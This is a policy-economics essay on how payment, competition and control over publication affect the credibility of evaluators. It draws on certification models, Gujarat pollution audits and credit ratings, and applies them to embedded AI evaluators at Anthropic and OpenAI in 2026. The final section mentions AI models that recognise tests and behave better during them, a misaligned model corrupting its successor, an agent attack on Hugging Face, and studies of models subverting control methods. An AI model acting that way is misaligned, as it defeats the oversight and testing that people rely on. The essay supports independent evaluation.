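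In the example with two pieces of evidence, suppose an observer has a prior of 0.7 that a system is safe, a threshold of 0.5 for endorsing it and no private signal. This observer would endorse without an evaluation. After a fail in the toughest evaluation, the probability of safety is 0.57, and the observer still endorses. After a fail in the neutral one, it is exactly 0.5, and the observer is indifferent. Only a fail in the easiest evaluation, which lowers the probability to 0.3, changes the decision. Of 100 systems, 21 would fail the easiest evaluation, 15 of them unsafe and 6 safe, so the observer would avoid 15 bad endorsements and give up 6 good ones (own calculation). An observer with a prior of 0.3 would not endorse without an evaluation, so the most valuable advice is a pass from the toughest evaluator.

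Calvert's adviser is therefore an evaluator with a low pass mark. Gill and Sgroi also treat dependence as leniency, describing standard-setting bodies of varying toughness as "ranging from fully independent to largely captive". But a low pass mark and a low χ have different effects. Observers can learn a lot from a lenient evaluator's fails and something from its passes, because both depend on the evidence. An evaluator that the developer controls completely never publishes a fail, and observers learn nothing from its passes.

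Observers also need to see a friendly evaluator's rejection to use it. A developer that can block publication has the strongest motive to do so when a sympathetic evaluator it chose rejects the system.

### What keeps a paid evaluator honest

So far χ has been a fixed number. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004; journal version 2005) asks when a certifier will choose to be honest. "Capture" here means that a producer pays the certifier for a favourable result.

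In Strausz's model, a new producer arrives each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. An honest certifier can learn the quality at a cost c and charges a fee p. Only producers with a quality above 2p apply, so uncertified products sell for their average quality, p. A false certificate of the highest quality would raise the price of a poor product from p to 1, and the certifier can demand the producer's whole gain of 1 − p as a bribe. The bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer, so Strausz multiplies it by a factor λ of at most 1.

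Buyers discover the true quality after they buy, and a certifier caught in one lie never gets another customer. It therefore compares the bribe with its future honest income, and stays honest if

(δ ÷ (1 − δ)) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p),

where δ is the value today of 1 earned in the next period. This is a rearrangement of Strausz's condition. The left side is the discounted value of honest business, and the right side is the value of the bribe.

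A low fee makes honesty hard to sustain, because the certifier has little future income to lose. If c is 0 and λ is 1, a certifier who charges 0.05 stays honest only if δ is at least 0.955, while one who charges the monopoly price of 0.25 needs a δ of only 0.857. Strausz finds that a price above the monopoly price can make honesty even easier to sustain, because it reduces what a producer gains from a false certificate. In this example, though, the best price for honesty, 0.29, lowers the required δ only to 0.854 (own calculation). Cheap evaluations are therefore risky, but the case for fees above the monopoly price looks weak.

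Competition has a similar effect to low fees. If two certifiers share the market equally at a fee of 0.25, each has half as much future business to protect, and the required δ rises from 0.857 to 0.923 (own calculation). Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. Competition among evaluators can also do harm by giving a developer more results to choose from, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model.

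The same argument explains why companies use outside certifiers. A producer could build its own reputation for honest claims, but if it sells only occasionally, it has little to lose by lying once. A certifier who works for many producers risks losing all their business by taking one bribe. When ten producers take turns selling, each needs a δ of at least 0.96 to be believed without a certifier (own calculation from Strausz's formula).

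In Strausz's model, each producer sells one product and disappears, so none can reward or punish the certifier later. But AI evaluators may depend on repeat business from a few developers. Suppose an evaluator has n equally valuable clients and loses any client whose system it fails. If it gives a false pass instead, it loses all its clients if someone exposes it and none otherwise. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is greater than 1 ÷ n, which is 5 per cent with 20 clients but 33 per cent with three (own calculation, not part of Strausz's model).

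In Strausz's model, a false pass is always discovered. But a false pass for a system with a dangerous capability may go unnoticed for years, so an evaluator's reputation is a weaker safeguard for claims about rare catastrophes than for claims about everyday reliability.

Rules that limit an evaluator's other business can also have mixed effects. The accounting firm Andersen certified Enron's false accounts as accurate, and allegedly received lucrative additional work in return. The United States responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which separates auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this separation may increase the threat of capture, because an honest auditor has less future income to lose. But it also makes bribes harder to pay, which lowers λ. Under his condition, the rule helps if it reduces λ by a larger proportion than it reduces honest profit.

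A less detailed certificate may help too. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by revealing less precise information, because this limits the bribes that producers can offer. In Strausz's market, a false certificate of the highest quality is worth 1 to a seller. If the certificate said only that the quality was in the top half, buyers would pay 0.75 for the product, and a false certificate would be worth less to the seller (own calculation). This is an argument against publishing detailed scores, but the model leaves out that publication also lets outsiders check the evaluator's verdict.

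### Which kinds of dependence lower credibility

A developer can make an evaluator dependent without ever asking for a false result, and not all forms of dependence lower χ.

The χ model fits payment most closely when the fee depends on the result. A fixed fee, paid in advance, gives the evaluator no direct reason to pass the system. But the evaluator may still hope for another contract, and that hope can lower χ even when the current contract has no flaws. Strausz's condition and the calculation with n clients both concern this hope. There is field evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings on how strongly payment affects results in practice.

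An evaluator can corrupt a result without taking a bribe, by skipping the work and issuing a pass. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 dubious tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz attributes that scandal mainly to the laboratory's wish to save costs. Skipped work and bribery have the same effect for an observer, so χ covers both. In the extreme case, a developer controls the whole process, so there is no evaluator and χ is zero. Sony Pictures, for example, paid a $325,000 fine in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper.

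Limits on access usually leave χ unchanged. They make an evaluation less accurate and easier to pass, but an honest evaluator still reports truthfully what it found. Observers should therefore ask about the test conditions rather than the evaluator's integrity. However, a threat to withdraw access after a bad report does lower χ, because an evaluator that needs access for its next study is in the same position as one that needs the next fee.

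Staff ties are harder to classify. An evaluator who used to work for the developer, or hopes to, may never falsify anything but may believe the innocent explanation whenever the evidence is mixed. This raises φ and makes the evaluator less tough. If observers know about it, they can treat the evaluator as easy and take its fails especially seriously, as Calvert's argument suggests. If they don't, they will overrate its passes. An evaluator who expects a job offer and changes a clear fail to a pass fits the χ model instead.

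Control over publication has the opposite effect to the one χ describes. If a developer can suppress a report but not alter it, and attempts the evaluation only once, a published pass is still honest and keeps its full weight as evidence. Only the absence of a report becomes harder to interpret. A right to edit the report is more dangerous than a right to block it, because the developer could then make a fail look like a pass.

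A developer that wants to be believed should therefore find out which form of dependence worries observers. A tougher pass mark can fully offset a sympathetic evaluator's leniency and partly offset a modest chance of improper influence. It does not help with a missing report, for which the remedy is registration or a right for the evaluator to publish.

### If observers cannot see credibility

All these calculations assume that observers know χ, and critics can fairly object that observers never do. No contract states the probability that an evaluator will give in to a developer's pressure, and even the evaluator may not know it until a developer applies that pressure.

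An observer who is unsure of χ needs only its average value to interpret a single result, because the chance that an unsafe system passes rises linearly as χ falls. For example, an observer who thinks χ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.8 should treat a pass as if χ were 0.9. This holds as long as the observer's doubts about the evaluator are unrelated to whether the system is safe. If observers' estimates of χ differ, the developer has to decide whom to convince, as it does when their thresholds differ.

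Misjudging an evaluator's credibility does harm whether observers trust it too much or too little. Suppose observers with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 trust an evaluator completely when its credibility is 0.8. The developer uses the evaluation that passes 43 per cent of unsafe systems, and its influence over the evaluator raises this to 54 per cent. Of 100 systems, observers endorse 68, and 38 of those are unsafe. If a good endorsement gains 1 and a bad one loses 1, observers lose an average of 0.08 per system, whereas they would have lost nothing without an evaluation. When observers are too suspicious, the developer of a safe system is worse off. In the example with private signals, if they put the credibility of a perfectly honest evaluator at 0.8, that developer's chance of endorsement is 0.70 instead of 0.91 (own calculations).

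A developer with an honest evaluator therefore has a reason to make the evaluator's independence visible, for instance by paying a fixed fee before the work starts or giving up its right to approve the report. Even a developer that could influence its evaluator might do better to give up that power. Lipnowski and colleagues find that the sender, here the developer, can achieve the same best outcome whether it learns of this power before or after announcing the evaluation.

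Observers can also learn about χ from an evaluator's record. Gill and Sgroi suggest that observers learn an evaluator's toughness from its history of passes and fails, and the same history contains evidence of influence. If the prior is 0.3, an honest evaluation that passes every safe system and 28.6 per cent of unsafe ones would pass half of all systems. At a credibility of 0.8, it would pass 60 per cent. But observers would need about 100 results before this 10-point gap was twice the standard error, and an evaluator that tests a dozen models a year would take more than eight years to produce them (own calculation).

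The more extreme suspicion that an evaluator passes everything is easier to test. Suppose observers think there is a 10 per cent chance that this is true, and a 90 per cent chance that the evaluator is honest and uses the neutral evaluation on systems that are as likely to be safe as not. After five consecutive passes, the probability that it passes everything rises to 78 per cent. A single published fail reduces it to zero. If nine systems in ten are safe and each piece of evidence is right with probability 0.9, five passes raise the probability only to 23 per cent (own calculation). An evaluator that publishes an early fail therefore makes its later passes more convincing. A cynical evaluator could do the same by failing a minor client and passing the important ones, so observers should look at whom it failed as well as how often.

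A record of verdicts is less useful than a record of which verdicts turned out to be right. Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender whose only source of credibility is its wish to keep a public record of accuracy. When the record shows all the feedback, persuasion often requires punishments that are wasteful for everyone, even if observers can check accuracy perfectly. When it shows only coarse summary statistics, the sender can achieve as much as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model without this waste. An AI evaluator could publish such a summary for claims about everyday reliability, but it may have no feedback to summarise for claims about rare catastrophes.

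## What happens when the evaluated party pays: pollution audits and credit ratings

In the previous section's models, an evaluator's credibility, χ, is a known number. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to measuring it. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed these terms for about half the eligible factories in two industrial regions and compared the auditors' reports between the two groups (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

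Under the old rules, auditors visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent their findings to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

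### New terms for the auditors

The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010, 233 under the new terms and 240 under the old. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 factories, which could therefore no longer look for lenient ones. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

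The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and by the same methods, so their readings served as the measure of true pollution. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old terms. At these factories, 84 per cent of the auditors' readings were within the legal limit, compared with 56 per cent of the colleges'. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'.

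Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Probability that a reported pass was true | 0.66 | 0.92 |

*Own calculation from Duflo and colleagues' estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.*

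If every false pass came from influence or skipped work, the auditors' credibility rose from about 0.35 to 0.86. Under the old terms, a pass raised the probability of compliance only from 0.56 to 0.66. A stricter limit would probably not have helped, because auditors who invented readings could have invented lower ones just as easily. An AI developer whose evaluator works on similar terms would gain little credibility by asking for a higher pass mark.

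The false reports came more from the terms of the work than from a few dishonest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of terms, those under the new terms were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The same comparison is less conclusive for the gap between the pollution levels that auditors reported and those that colleges measured, because the difference between the two sets of terms was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

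Factories also polluted less once the regulator received more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories audited under the new terms, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

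The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than one case in ten when a reading exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than seven in ten when it was more than ten times the limit. Factories therefore responded to the level at which penalties became likely, which was well above the official limit.

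Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package and had too few factories to test them separately. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time.

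They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee and still skip the work. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients even when someone checks the readings. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for an honest audit.

The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. About three in ten factories also filed no report in a given year, under either set of terms.

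### When issuers began to pay for ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA at the top to D for default. Agencies at first charged the investors who used their ratings. In the early 1970s they switched to charging the companies that issue bonds, at a time when cheap photocopying was making it easy for investors to share ratings without paying (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

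The two leading agencies began charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

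Jiang and colleagues studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and found that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category once issuers paid for them. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only where S&P could expect a higher fee or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

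*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) disputes the idea that these higher ratings were worse. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Becker and Milbourn explain that agencies take a company's private information into account only if the company pays for the rating, which is one possible reason for the improvement.

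Both accounts may be partly right. If the issuer pays, the agency could get better evidence but also have a reason to interpret it generously, so deciding who pays may mean choosing between a knowledgeable evaluator and an independent one. But better information does not obviously explain why ratings rose where fees were higher.

Evidence from a later period supports the conflict-of-interest explanation. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers, relative to S&P's, after Moody's listed on the stock market in 2000. The difference was larger for clients that presented Moody's with a greater conflict of interest, and there was little sign that the higher ratings predicted default any better.

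Charging someone other than the issuer does not guarantee accurate ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with S&P and Fitch, which issuers pay. They found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but argues that banning issuer payment would not by itself make ratings more accurate.

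Investors who pay for credit ratings also have an interest in the results. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that clients' holdings can bias the ratings they pay for, although the bias is smaller when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An industry comment in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* says ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades. Similarly, a hospital that already relies on an AI system might be reluctant to pay for an evaluation that the system could fail.

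### A third agency enters

Moody's and S&P long dominated credit rating, and regulators hoped that more competition would improve ratings. A third agency, Fitch, then increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could use data from 1995 to 2006 to compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed across industries.

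The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch's share rose. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. With controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the estimate was one in nine and only marginally significant. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

The older agencies also appear to have become less accurate, as well as less tough, as Fitch's share grew. Their ratings became a worse guide to bond yields and to default. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies with risky "speculative grade" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

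Evaluation shopping is unlikely to be the cause, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. Issuers therefore could not avoid a bad rating by refusing to pay. Becker and Milbourn think competition changed the agencies' behaviour by reducing the future profits that an honest reputation protects.

Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that default had not become harder to predict. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) challenged the causal claim. It re-examined the role of Fitch's market share with controls for this problem, and compared the theory that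 competition inflates ratings with the theory that agencies protect their reputations. The figures above are therefore safer to read as associations than as effects of competition.

Competition has not always pushed ratings upwards. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and finds that the older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have used relatively lenient ratings to gain market share. Agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings for market share when regulatory pressure was stronger.

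### Why trusting buyers matter

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models the credit rating market with three problems. Agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Issuers gain from buying an inflated rating only because these investors believe it.

In an early version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, or when the agencies expect to lose less from a damaged reputation. They also predict that agencies inflate ratings more in booms than in recessions. Demand for AI is growing quickly, and many customers have little experience judging evaluations, so an AI evaluator might easily find trusting readers.

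The model gives a second reason to doubt that competition helps. For a given rating policy, two agencies serve investors worse than one because the issuer can shop between them, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. Bolton and colleagues argue that requiring issuers to pay before the agency proposes a rating and making every rating public would together substantially reduce the conflicts of interest. OpenAI has promised never to make payment depend on results, which serves the same purpose as requiring payment upfront, but its right to approve publications conflicts with the disclosure rule.

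### When reputation is enough

Defenders of payment by issuers reply that investors' trust is worth more to an agency than any single fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this defence, but also cites several studies in which how agencies were paid affected their ratings.

Some evidence supports the defence. A 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, cited by Becker and Milbourn, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Its data run from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still gaining market share in many industries. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this did not prevent widespread false reporting.

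Who pays evaluators and how soon their accuracy becomes clear both seem to affect whether concern for reputation keeps them accurate. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with equity analysts, who forecast how shares will perform. Other researchers found that competition among analysts had positive effects. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts are short-term, so clients soon learn who was right. Rating agencies, by contrast, first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before the bonds mature.

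The threat of exposure deters an evaluator less the longer exposure is likely to take. Suppose a false pass earns the evaluator 1 unit immediately, and exposure would destroy its reputation, which is worth 12 units in future business, or 6 if a rival takes half the market. Each year before exposure makes that loss count for 10 per cent less. The evaluator stays honest if its expected loss from a false pass, after this discount, is greater than 1 unit.

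| Chance and timing of exposure | Expected loss, no rival | Expected loss, one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, almost at once | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 20%, after three years | 1.75 | 0.87 |
| 20%, after ten years | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 1%, almost at once | 0.12 | 0.06 |

*Own calculation.*

Reputation is enough to keep the evaluator honest when checks are quick, even if it has a rival. If checks are delayed by three years, reputation is enough only when there is no rival. If the delay is ten years, or exposure is very unlikely, reputation is not enough with or without a rival.

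The calculation leaves out how a rival can help by exposing a careless evaluator or giving clients an alternative. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative. They conclude that reputation probably works best with modest competition.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Claims about an AI system's everyday reliability resemble pollution readings, while claims about rare catastrophes are closer to the last row of the table. Credit ratings fall somewhere in between, because defaults come long after the rating but happen often enough for researchers to judge an agency's record.

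Repeat checks could still help with claims about catastrophes, because they do not require waiting for one. A second team can run the same tests on the same model and see whether the first team reported its results honestly. In one respect this is easier than rechecking a factory in Gujarat, where pollution varied from day to day, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the evaluator tested.

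But the second team would check the evaluator's credibility, not the accuracy of its tests. If the tests cannot detect a dangerous capability, both teams will miss it. The colleges in Gujarat had an advantage because a pollution reading directly measures what the regulator wants to limit. Factories also knew the audit dates in advance and could have run cleaner on those days, much as a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

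A regulator with enough AI evaluations could decide where to check first by looking for capability scores that cluster just below developers' danger thresholds. Clustering alone would not prove that the evaluators were dishonest, since a developer may have trained its model to stay just below the threshold. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings were needed to rule out the equivalent explanation, that factories were cutting pollution only as much as the law required.

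Random assignment would be harder to copy. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few outside bodies can evaluate the most advanced models. An evaluator may also need a long time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments for complex work might last longer than a year. A regulator could assign the evaluators, and developers could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator would depend on pleasing the company it evaluated.

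If developers continue to choose who evaluates them, lenient evaluators may win market share. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch rated the same bonds about 0.2 steps higher than its two rivals did, which is consistent with it competing partly through generous ratings. An AI evaluator without a track record could do the same, and established ones might relax their standards to keep their clients. Evaluators that take no money from developers would face less of this pressure, but they could still lose access to a developer that preferred a more lenient evaluator.

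Such a decline would be hard to detect. Becker and Milbourn had almost 20,000 yearly company ratings and a record of later defaults, whereas AI evaluators have published far fewer verdicts and their errors may never come to light. A large customer or insurer could reduce the reward for leniency by listing the evaluators whose results it will accept. It would then need repeat checks to decide which evaluators to keep.

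## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access to unreleased models and internal processes. These evaluators can collect much better evidence than one who gets a finished model for a week. But the developer still chooses them and has a say in what they study and publish.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. A misaligned model could do harm while only the company is using it, for instance by corrupting its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and those procedures include whether monitoring covers every copy in use. Models may also recognise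 that they are being tested. Apollo gives the example of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The behaviour arose early in development, so a test of the finished model would have come too late.

A short visit may not be enough either. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the attack at OpenAI. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

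### The September promises

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

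Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want independent evaluators who are not owned by a developer, do no other significant business with it, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They want each developer to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators, they say, should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects interests such as trade secrets and public safety. Evaluators should be protected from retaliation, including by funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should also have the access of a highly privileged employee and be able to talk candidly with staff one-on-one.

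The signatories include Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, both in a personal capacity. Their organisations later agreed terms with OpenAI, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves. Its conditions would make an evaluation more credible and accurate, but they don't determine how stringent it should be, because they set no pass mark and don't require a developer to act on the findings.

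OpenAI published its own four priority areas and seven principles for assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle is to allow time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but is harder to justify for a flaw in how the company makes decisions.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that pledge without giving any evaluator the same access as an employee.

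In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR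 researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights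 after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody asks it to be.

METR began working with Anthropic's internal data on 12 August and published two reports on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also saw informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It gave these little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed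 up a whole company by the same amount.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument because the evidence in this case is itself the dangerous information. But METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.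 Readers have only METR's interpretation of it, whereas they could choose among METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

McCandlish also says this work is separate from the pledge to embed evaluators. The terms of this work favoured Anthropic more, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only narrow categories of it. The November reports therefore reveal little about how the October terms will work.

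### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. California sued the company at about the same time. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Many observers probably already doubted OpenAI's safety, so the company needed an endorsement strong enough to persuade them.

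According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, and sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

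| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Access | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | – | METR, on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Narrow categories; METR may dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | – | Apollo and OpenAI agree on four claims | Agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
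| METR at OpenAI | – | METR, within one training run | Samples and records from that run | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Agreed topic: OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | "Deep access", without further detail | – |

*A dash marks a term for which a brief search found no published statement.*

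OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power, equipment and a workspace, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment from the company. Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Apollo Research tries to limit conflicts of interest by recusing staff from evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest.

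Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Observers should probably treat what Goodfire publishes as a supplier's research, which may be excellent but would be a poor basis for an endorsement.

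### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

OpenAI can limit what Apollo and Transluce publish, but only on certain grounds. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

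The stricter limit bars Transluce from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Harm during internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, so this limit excludes some of the results that observers most need. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to this committee. The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, is part of the foundation's board, and the terms provide no outside arbiter.

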